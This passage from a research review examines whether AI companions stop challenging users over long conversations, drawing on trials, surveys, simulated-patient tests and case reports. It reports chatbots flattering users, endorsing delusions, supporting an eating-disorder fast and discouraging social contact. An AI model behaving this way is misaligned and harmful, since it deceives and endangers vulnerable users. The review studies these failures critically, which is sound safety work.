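The same paper includes much longer histories from 52 people, who donated about 140,000 prompts they had sent to AI assistants, some dating back to December 2022. Excluding requests for help with writing, the odds that a personal question was an oracle question rose by 58% a year within the same person. A study that uses chat logs to measure challenge would have to allow for this, because opportunities for challenge may become more frequent or more explicit as people get used to a chatbot. Someone who asks, "Was I wrong to shout at him?" gives the chatbot a more direct opening to disagree than someone who asks how to stay calm in arguments.

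Although the trial wasn't designed to test whether bots challenge users less over time, its logs could also help answer that question. Each conversation began with no history and ran for up to 20 turns under fixed instructions. Researchers could score the challenging bot's replies turn by turn to see whether it objected less often as the conversation went on, even though it was instructed to keep objecting.

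### A month with a friendlier chatbot

An earlier long trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, followed 981 people for 28 days. It varied whether they typed to ChatGPT or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal subjects. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial did not assign people to more or less agreeable chatbots.

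Later that year, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute did vary the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered how "relationship-seeking" a model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user's life. As in the work on the Assistant Axis, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations and pushed the model along it:

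new activations = *h* + *λv*,

where *h* is the original activations, *v* is the relationship-seeking direction and *λ* is the dose. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal (*λ* = −1) to intensely warm (*λ* = 1). Users can't easily talk a model out of this kind of change, as they sometimes can with written instructions.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

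At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first.

Attachment, measured by weekly ratings of how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, followed a different pattern. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking models, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" a thing more while "liking" it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. There was about one additional case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a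 cold one, and one for every 11 when the topics were also personal.

The researchers detected no improvement in people's emotional health or social lives after a month of these conversations. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so they had probably missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

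The trial is only indirect evidence about whether companions challenge users, because relationship-seeking and sycophancy are different traits. The two may also be changing differently across the industry. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

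The two long trials also produced different results on whether the appeal lasts. The appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm model faded, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept rating the sycophantic bot as more helpful and understanding than the others until the end of the trial. Perhaps people get bored with a chatbot's personality sooner than with being told they are right. This is a guess, because the trials used different models, countries and questions, but a single trial that varied warmth and agreement separately could test it.

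### A year with Character.AI

Trials rarely last more than a month. For longer periods, researchers depend on surveys of people who choose their own companions and decide how much to use them.

The Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also measured well-being. Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But among people with the same intensity of use, those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48). The gap was wider among companionship users who used chatbots more intensively or said they confided in them more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, but that companionship didn't appear to make up for the close relationships they lacked.

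The survey measured everything once, so it can't show that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which is how a Stanford news item (2026) describes the finding. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and confide in it.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with Character.AI users about a year after first surveying them. Of the original 1,182 people, 439 responded again. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. They also tended to confide in chatbots more and use them more for companionship, even after the researchers controlled for how much they did so in the first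 survey.

Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, but the two were linked indirectly. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged later, and higher engagement later went with lower well-being. Through this link, someone one standard deviation more engaged at the start would be expected to score only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being.

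Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with others, because heavier users reported less in-person contact. But they measured later engagement, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey. A person who became depressed in the spring, stopped going out and turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months and found signs that loneliness and turning to AI for companionship influence each other. Lonely people may seek out chatbots for company, which may make them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

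These long surveys provide little evidence on whether companions challenge users, because the questions are about the user. Of the 439 people who returned to Zhang and colleagues' survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. If their characters had objected more than other people's did, that would suggest that users tend to stay with companions that agree with them, but the survey measured users' engagement and well-being, not the characters' replies. People who used chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return for the second survey, so the users with the most experience of a long relationship are probably underrepresented. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but could do so only for differences they had measured.

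### Do people want to be challenged?

People don't generally say they want validation from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a problem and rate how much they would want different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more care (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from a person than from an AI, but about as much information from either.

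They chose differently when they tried the bots. Five hundred people had a three-turn conversation with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging bots, without being told which was which, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic bot. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging bot were more likely to call its advice objective.

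Nearly half of the participants therefore preferred a bot that didn't flatter them, even though three turns gave an objection little time to prove useful. Someone told that their resignation letter is too angry may be grateful a few days later, but a test like this measures only their immediate reaction. Kirk and colleagues make a related point about training, which relies on such quick judgements. Their participants initially overestimated how much they would like a warm model later. For sycophancy, the three-week trial gives less reason to hope that people will come to like it less on their own.

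People's choices also depend on what they are trying to do. *LLMs as Oracles* showed 198 people pairs of replies to personal questions, one from an ordinary model and the other from a version trained to leave more of the judgement to the user. People asked only which reply they preferred tended to choose the ordinary one. Those asked to imagine that they wanted to reason through the situation themselves chose the other reply more often than the first group did, though not clearly more than half the time.

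The 52 people who donated their prompts showed a similar gap between how they used AI and how they wanted to use it. After seeing an analysis of their own chats, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 22 leaned towards it helping them reach their own conclusion, 6 leaned towards it telling them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. One participant wondered, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

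People can want to think for themselves without wanting to be contradicted. A chatbot can lay out options without objecting to anything, and it can also challenge a user by bluntly telling them what to do. Of the same 52 people, 58% said they turned to AI for personal questions because it felt less judgemental than a person. They might welcome a chatbot asking about their reasoning but resent it judging that reasoning.

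Users can prefer a comforting chatbot and still notice its drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' first survey, many Character.AI users credited their chatbots with emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Others complained of dependence or withdrawal from people, and some worried that the chatbots had changed what they expected from real relationships. About a third of respondents to the Elon survey said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

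### What users can report about a change in the chatbot

In these trials, people's feelings about a chatbot changed while the chatbot itself did not, which provides an unusual check on people's reports. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic bot had the same instructions in every session and no memory of previous ones, yet people felt better understood by it as the weeks went by. In Kirk and colleagues' trial the dose was also fixed, but people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. If these participants had been using an ordinary app, the first group might have said that their companion was getting to know them, and the second that it had become distant, even though the change was in themselves.

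In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated relationship-seeking models as more personalised even when the models had no access to earlier chats. Participants noticed when a model did have access, but this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Other experiments have found that stored memories can make models more sycophantic. If that happened in this trial, it did not show up in the ratings of likeability and helpfulness.

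In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions and had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw the chatbot differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of it had begun to converge on their views of those companions. This means researchers can study companionship without access to a commercial app, but it also suggests that users who call a new chatbot supportive or critical may partly be describing the companion they already use.

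People also misremember their own behaviour. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most often. The donors also tended to underestimate how often they asked it for verdicts, even though they had typed those requests themselves. They are probably no better at remembering how often it disagreed with them a year ago. It is even harder to remember when the chatbot should have objected but didn't, since the user may never have realised that there was anything to object to.

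Users can notice a sudden change more easily than a gradual one, as many did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Specific memories, such as "It used to tell me when I was being unfair to my sister", are also more useful than general impressions because researchers can check them against the chat log.

People can also tell a challenging bot from a sycophantic one. At the end of the three-week trial, participants rated how much their bot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings broadly matched the styles the researchers had assigned. A survey of companion users could ask for the same ratings every week, starting in the first week. Half of the participants would use their own companion, and the other half would use a bot with fixed instructions and no memory. Any drift in the fixed bot's ratings would show how much people's standards shift even when the bot stays the same. If ratings of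 challenge fell much faster for the real companions, researchers could read the logs to see whether the companions had changed or the users had given them less to object to.

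## Tests and case reports involving emotionally vulnerable users

An AI companion that rarely objects is most dangerous for people who have few other checks on what they believe or plan. These include people who are lonely, depressed, anxious or prone to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions), and many adolescents. A diagnosis alone doesn't determine the risk. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy, to produce delusional thinking.

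A companion that fails to object harms vulnerable users in different ways. A lonely user may have nobody else to question her beliefs, and if she drops a friend because her companion agreed that the friend hates her, she becomes more isolated. A depressed user may be certain that her friends would be happier without her, and a companion that mirrors her mood gives her no reason to doubt it. Someone approaching a first psychotic episode loses time when treatment could help. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, cite research in which psychotherapy at this early stage substantially reduced the chance of developing psychosis. Adolescents are still learning how to argue and make up, and a companion that never disagrees gives them no practice. Enya Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in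 which 25% reported using chatbots for mental health support.

A chatbot can harm anxious users by contradicting their fears. Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) or health anxiety may ask repeatedly whether a mole is cancer. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, patients with either condition reported that the urge to ask was hard to resist. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, each reassuring answer brings momentary relief but strengthens the obsession, and a chatbot supplies such answers quickly, patiently and agreeably. Every "No, it isn't cancer" contradicts the user's fear, so a simple count of challenges would give this chatbot a high score. It would be more useful to challenge the repeated questioning, for example by pointing out that the user has asked four times today. The same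 paper suggests helping patients to cut down on reassurance gradually, but nobody has yet tested its proposals for chatbot use.

### When clinicians contradict a patient

Psychiatrists question delusions even with patients they have just met. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* analysed 14 meetings with newly admitted patients and found three common approaches, each used in at least 12 meetings. Psychiatrists asked what the patient believed, explored how the belief affected the patient's life, and questioned whether it was true, either by challenging it directly or by offering another explanation. Helping someone check a belief against the evidence in this way is called *reality-testing*.

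Clinical guidance also warns against confronting patients bluntly, partly because a patient who feels attacked may stop listening. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the recommended approach as "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging the person's experience without agreeing with the delusion. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* notes that a doctor's first response to a delusion may determine whether the patient accepts treatment. A companion's user can leave more easily than a patient can, by closing the app or opening one that agrees.

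Supporting users without contradicting them is sometimes better. Some odd experiences pass, and Sterna and colleagues argue that people having them need help to feel less distressed and to see that such experiences are common. Therapists also prefer people to find the flaw in a belief themselves. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), one of the 17 therapists interviewed said that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach on their own. On this view, asking the user what Mia actually said helps more than telling her that Mia doesn't hate her.

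Scholich and colleagues gave therapists and seven chatbots, including Replika, the same two scripts of five or six messages. The chatbots reassured the user eight times as often as the therapists did (1.6 times against 0.2). They asked for more detail only half as often (3.4 times against 6.6), even though they wrote 3.6 times as many words. They also affirmed the user more, but no more than their extra length would explain.

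The therapists avoided telling the user what to do about a family dispute, but said they would be blunt and directive with someone who was suicidal. The chatbots gave plenty of instructions about the family dispute but became vague when the user mentioned suicide, and only three of the seven gave a specific number to call. The conversations were very short, so the study doesn't measure whether chatbots' responses change over long interactions. The chatbots date from May 2024, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

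### Replika and nine simulated users

Most tests involving vulnerable users look at general assistants, but *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika. Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine invented users. Eight were a man and a woman with each of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder, and the ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture associated with hostility towards women. Each had a paid account with Replika set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

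The simulated users began with about 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges, since a companion may treat a new account differently. Each then went through four scenarios written for their condition and five that all nine users shared. There were 25 scenarios, each capped at 15 turns, and the dataset contains 1,674 exchanges.

GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. The published rates for the individual scenarios average higher, at about 18%, probably because the overall figure also includes the introductory chat. GPT-5 matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if the sample resembled the rest of the data, labeling every exchange harmless would have matched about 85%.

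A separate program classified the main emotion in each reply as curiosity in 39.8% of cases and caring in 20.7%, and almost never as disapproval or disappointment. Replika may still have challenged users, because a challenge phrased as a question, such as "Did she say why?", would probably count as curiosity. The labels for type of reply are more direct evidence. Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of replies, redirected the conversation in 3.3%, and refused something or set a boundary in 1.4%, although about half of the labels given to the simulated users' messages marked a harmful belief, a risk or hostility.

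Supportive or mirroring replies were most often harmful, at 71.8%, when the user had announced a risky plan. In one exchange, a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to support the plan.

| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| Trauma: using alcohol or drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
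| Depression: passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Replika responded much better to depressed users when they talked about suicide than when they were withdrawing from friends. When they were withdrawing, it said things like "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The zero for anxiety may be too generous. Juneja and Lomidze credit Replika with reassuring anxious users safely, but if those users used reassurance as people with health anxiety do, the reassurance could be part of the problem, and a judge looking at one exchange at a time would not notice.

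The main results are averages over whole scenarios, so they show a low level of challenge but not whether that level changed within a scenario. Juneja and Lomidze have made their data available, so other researchers could compare the first and last few turns of each scenario. Comparing early scenarios with later ones would be less informative, because every simulated user discussed their own condition before the shared topics.

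The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI and judged 35.7% of its replies harmful. Again, harm was most common when the chatbot supported or mirrored a user who had announced a risky plan.

### Distress with and without a delusion

A model might fail a deluded user because it doesn't detect the distress, or because it detects the distress but treats the delusion as true. To distinguish these possibilities, Aquilina and colleagues created 30 simulated users, each with two matched sets of 16-turn conversations, one about distress alone and one in which the same distress came with a delusion. The delusions were that the chatbot was conscious, that the user had a genuine and exclusive relationship with it, or that God had given the user a mission. Both versions opened with the same ordinary turns, then moved through mild and moderate distress to four turns involving self-harm, suicidal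 thoughts or a wish to harm others.

An LLM judge scored whether the model challenged, ignored or endorsed the delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 ignored or endorsed it in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open-weight models. These percentages come unusually close to measuring how often a model failed to challenge the delusion when it had the chance. They slightly understate that rate because turns with no delusional content counted as safe.

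The judge also checked whether the model urged the user to seek help from professionals or other people. The table covers the final four turns.

| Model | Replies urging help: distress only | Distress with a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 6% |

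The weaker models did detect the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues had them rate it before replying, they gave the highest rating to at least 88% of the final turns that included a delusion, nearly the same share as for final turns without one.

As the deluded user got worse, Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more. It urged the user to seek help in 67% of its replies at the first sign of mild distress and in nearly all of them by turn 8. OLMo and Qwen stayed near zero throughout, although their rate of intervention rose when the same user was distressed but not deluded. A test that checked only for a downward trend would miss their failure to intervene more as the deluded user got worse.

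To find out what distinguished the delusional failures, Aquilina and colleagues examined 50 matched pairs of conversations. They counted unbroken runs of replies that accepted the user's premise without question, and runs of replies that offered emotional validation. They then measured how the length of these runs related to whether the model urged the user to seek help in the final turns.

| Type of run | Correlation with urging help: distress only | Distress with a delusion |
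|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's premises | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| Emotional validation | about −0.33 | about −0.33 |

Accepting a user's premise does no obvious harm when the user is only distressed, since the premise may well be true. When the user had a delusion, the AI urged them to get help only 24% of the time after four or more such replies in a row, compared with 60% in the distress-only conversations. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with less intervention whether or not the user had a delusion, so warmth wasn't harmless, but it doesn't explain why the results were worse with delusions.

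Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to intervene later. In one conversation, a student told Qwen that he had stopped going to the dining hall, and Qwen praised this as protecting his energy. When he disclosed self-harm four turns later, Qwen described that as meaningful too.

The correlations don't establish that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, because they combine six very different models. Some accept nearly every premise and rarely intervene, while others do the opposite, which would produce a negative correlation even if earlier replies had no effect. A test could settle this by replaying the conversations with a few of the model's early replies rewritten to question the premise.

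Of the two safest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' emotions in delusional conversations, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.38 for GPT-5.5. When a user wanted to be understood rather than "fixed", GPT-5.5 replied, "I can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself." It then suggested what to say to a crisis line.

### Four trajectories over thirty messages

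Delusions usually develop from less alarming ideas, so a good listener has to decide when to start doubting. Sterna and colleagues wrote 30 messages, representing one a day, in the voice of a stressed, isolated man whose questions about online privacy gradually turn into psychotic beliefs, some of them about the chatbot itself. They sent the messages in the same order to 15 models, each as a single 30-turn conversation.

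Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from stage 1 (taking the messages at face value) to stage 4 (consistently treating them as signs of a mental health problem). Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Premature medical framing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raised mental health on day 3 and immediately advised the user to step back from the chatbot |
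| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Raised mental health on days 7 and 14 and held that view from days 21 and 24, but never advised a break from the chatbot |
| Late, unstable recognition | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1 | Raised mental health only between days 21 and 26, with most going back and forth |
| Building the delusion together | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Stayed at stage 1 for all 30 days |

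Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are missing from this list, arguably handled the conversation best. Opus 4.5 raised mental health on day 5 and held that view from day 10, while Sonnet 4.5 raised it on day 6 and held that view from day 9. From day 7 on, both advised the user to step back.

To compare how suddenly the models changed, Sterna and colleagues fitted the curve

*m*(*t*) = 1 + (*L* − 1) / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>50</sub>)</sup>),

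where *m*(*t*) is the stage on day *t*, *L* is the level at which the curve flattens out, *t*<sub>50</sub> is the day on which the model is halfway there, and *k* is the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.1, *k* was about 10, which means that it made practically the whole change within a day. It took the man's messages at face value for about three weeks, then switched on day 21. On day 30 it ended the conversation instead of answering. The GPT-5.1 models changed much more gradually, and Claude Opus 3 swung back and forth so much that the curve didn't fit.

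Eleven of the 15 models became more likely to question the user at some point as the conversation got longer. But the scripted messages also became more alarming, so the later ones might have had the same effect without any history. Sending the day-21 message on its own would show how much the previous 20 had contributed.

The results for the four models that stayed at stage 1 come closest to showing that models challenge users less over time. Over the 30 days, these models gave fewer factual explanations and more emotional support. They may have increasingly comforted the user instead of correcting them, since a factual explanation of how advertising works can correct a suspicion that someone is targeting the user personally. But the raters' category for factual explanations also included replies that fed the delusion, and their ratings of emotional support were unreliable.

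Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 should have tried reality-testing and explanation before telling the man to leave. Whether it was too quick is a matter of judgement. By day 3, he had mentioned stress, a bad night's sleep and a fear that someone was watching him through his devices. But companies do track people online, so some of his questions had true but worrying answers. Treating such questions as symptoms could confirm his feeling that nobody takes him seriously.

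Each model had only one conversation, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, whatever the model said. When a model urged the man to take a break on day 7, he returned on day 8 without acknowledging the advice. Models may have kept advising him to leave partly because he never reacted to it.

### The chat app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which lets them send thousands of messages automatically. Nicholls and colleagues did this in their replay tests, as did *DelusionEval*. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether such results also hold in the app that people actually use. The Princeton-led team used 14 opening messages to start conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the interface and in the ChatGPT app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model,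 Kimi K2, played a user who was manic, psychotic or drawn to conspiracies and pseudoscience. In the app, research assistants pasted in each message by hand.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, through the interface as in the app. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse in the app. So researchers can't assume that interface tests exaggerate or understate the problem.

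In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as GPT-4o, but it was still sycophantic more often than it pushed back. Kirgis and colleagues report nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, but they weighted each instance by its strength, from 1 to 3, so strong sycophancy in fewer replies could produce the same figure.

The two models also differed in when they referred users to help. In the app, they did so about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased towards the end. A benchmark that reported only the average would have missed GPT-4o's decline, which occurred as the user's beliefs had time to develop. Referring someone to help isn't the same as disputing a belief, but this is a rare measurement of a downward trend in a product that people use as a companion.

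The team also compared its October 2025 results with August tests of the same GPT-5 interface. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by roughly ten to one. By October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

The numbers are small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations from influencing later ones. They suspect that memory would make matters worse but couldn't test this.

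### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

All these tests use a script or a language model to play the vulnerable person. Researchers have mostly checked whether the simulated user follows instructions. Two raters with clinical training confirmed that Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users expressed the intended level of distress. Juneja and Lomidze had their simulated users complete standard questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition. But a model given a description of a depressed person will naturally answer a depression questionnaire as that person would.

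In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic simulated patient. Their simulator maps how a person's thoughts, feelings, behaviour and circumstances affect one another. For example, anxiety leads to avoiding people, which deepens isolation and causes more anxiety. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed four simulated patients for 15 minutes apiece. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but was rated less consistent in its role than the best of the other simulators (3.87 against 4.47).

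Li and colleagues say that the simulator seeming realistic to clinicians doesn't prove that it works like a real patient's mind. Clinicians also know how patients talk in an interview, but they seldom see how those patients write to a companion late at night after months of familiar conversation.

Simulated users don't get bored, fall asleep or call a relative as real users do, and these differences could distort a trend. In the Replika audit, a second program rewrote messages that strayed from the character or the scenario. This could have stopped a simulated user from being persuaded, which would make challenge look less effective than it is. Some simulated behaviour is also absurd. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while still chatting, and GPT-5 went along with it.

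The rankings of models seem more reliable than the exact rates. Li and colleagues used 42 SimAI users to test three models in long conversations and found Claude Opus 4.5 safest, GPT-4o riskiest, and Gemini 3 Pro in between. Nicholls and colleagues had found the same order with a researcher playing the patient. To check the rates, a researcher could take logs from consenting users, have a simulator write the next user message, and compare how often a model challenges the simulated message and the real one.

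### What individual cases show

Case reports show what can happen to real people, but not how often it happens, because doctors write up the patients who reach hospital and journalists report the most dramatic stories. Simulations aren't fully independent evidence for these accounts, because researchers often base the simulated users on them. Aquilina and colleagues, for example, based their 30 simulated users on 40 published cases, including news reports and court documents.

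*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts from the chats of a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice, which is worse than failing to challenge him. But excerpts can't show whether it had questioned him more at the start, and the drug use behind his mania could have caused delusions without any chatbot.

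Enya Aquilina's patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The bot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her symptoms closely resembled the chats, but she also had a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, so the chatbot may have shaped her delusions without causing her illness.

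A log of that length could show whether the bot ever questioned what she said and later stopped. The case report describes what the bot said but doesn't count its opportunities to challenge her or compare the first month with the third. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 harmed users could also show such a change, but they haven't been analyzed for it.

Case reports can leave the order of events unclear. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of treatment and was by then spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have been undermining his treatment, or he may have withdrawn to it because the treatment wasn't working.

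Lawsuits can make chat logs public, but the lawyers who draft a complaint choose the messages that best support their client. Aquilina and colleagues' sources include filings in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought over her son's suicide, and *Irwin v. OpenAI*. They mark both as allegations on which no court has ruled. A few messages from the final week can show that a chatbot failed to object when it should have, but the parties would have to produce the early messages, including the unremarkable ones, to show that it had objected more readily months before. Character.AI has settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so no trial will put those users' full histories before a court.

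## Measures meant to preserve challenge in long conversations

Developers can try to keep a companion from going along with its user by changing the model, as activation capping and Anthropic's retraining of Claude do. They can also change the text the model reads before it replies, interrupt the conversation, or replace the model. Most of these measures target crises and delusions rather than everyday disagreement, and few have evidence from long interactions.

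### Telling the model how delusional the user sounds

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, gave chatbots a running estimate of how delusional their simulated users sounded. They based these users on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. GPT-5-nano read five of a person's posts and imitated that person in a conversation with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. They based a comparison group on people who posted about subjects such as cooking and physics.

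A classifier scored each user message from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts from the delusion-related communities. The researchers then repeated the first group's conversations, but added the score of the user's latest message to the model's instructions and told the model to respond "accordingly".

| Model | Change in score per turn, no feedback | With feedback | Comparison group, no feedback |
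|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

The feedback turned a rise into a fall of about the same size, but it didn't bring users down to the level of the comparison group. With Qwen, the average score over the conversation fell from 0.72 to 0.54, while the comparison group averaged 0.37.

The conversations had 34 turns, which seems to mean 34 messages, since the printed examples have 17 from each side. The researchers also tested Qwen in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. The rise without feedback was steeper in the longer conversations, and the feedback still reversed it at 50 turns. That is encouraging, but a user could exchange 50 messages in one evening.

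The score measures the user's language, not whether the chatbot disagreed. In one example, a user believes that a website's moderators are targeting them. Without the score, the model responded with a question about whether the user had noticed other signs of being watched. With the score, it responded that it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation usually works. The second reply is safer, but it barely disputes the belief. A model could also lower the score just by changing the subject, because the classifier learned to distinguish paranoia forums from cookery forums. A simulated user may follow such a change more readily than a person with a fixed delusion would.

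The study also lacks a comparison with a fixed instruction, such as a standing reminder not to endorse delusions. Without one, it is unclear whether the changing score helped or the words "delusion score" were enough to make the models careful. The original rise is also less certain for GPT-5. When the researchers skipped the step that matched the two groups on writing style and activity, GPT-5's slope without feedback was almost flat (−0.001).

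### Starting afresh and remembering less

A user can remove the earlier turns from the context by starting a new conversation. This should help with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, which endorsed Lee's simulation delusion more after a long history. It could be harmful with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which used the same history to recognise that he was unwell.

Turning memory off also keeps a stored profile out of the new conversation, and Pulipaka and colleagues found in *PersistBench* that this substantially reduced sycophancy. They also tried recalling only memories that were similar enough in meaning to the user's message. Raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% cut the failure rate on the sycophancy tests from 88% to 14%, but increased the failure rate on questions that required a memory from 20% to 97%. Letting a second model choose which memories to pass on harmed useful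 recall less, but hardly reduced sycophancy.

A companion that can't remember the user's sister or illness is poor company, and it can't notice that the user has now fallen out with a fifth friend. Better notes might avoid some of these problems. *Recalling Too Well* tested three changes to Mem0, the memory system that had produced the most consistent sycophancy.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct answers on a recall test |
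|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With notes drawn from the chatbot's replies too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

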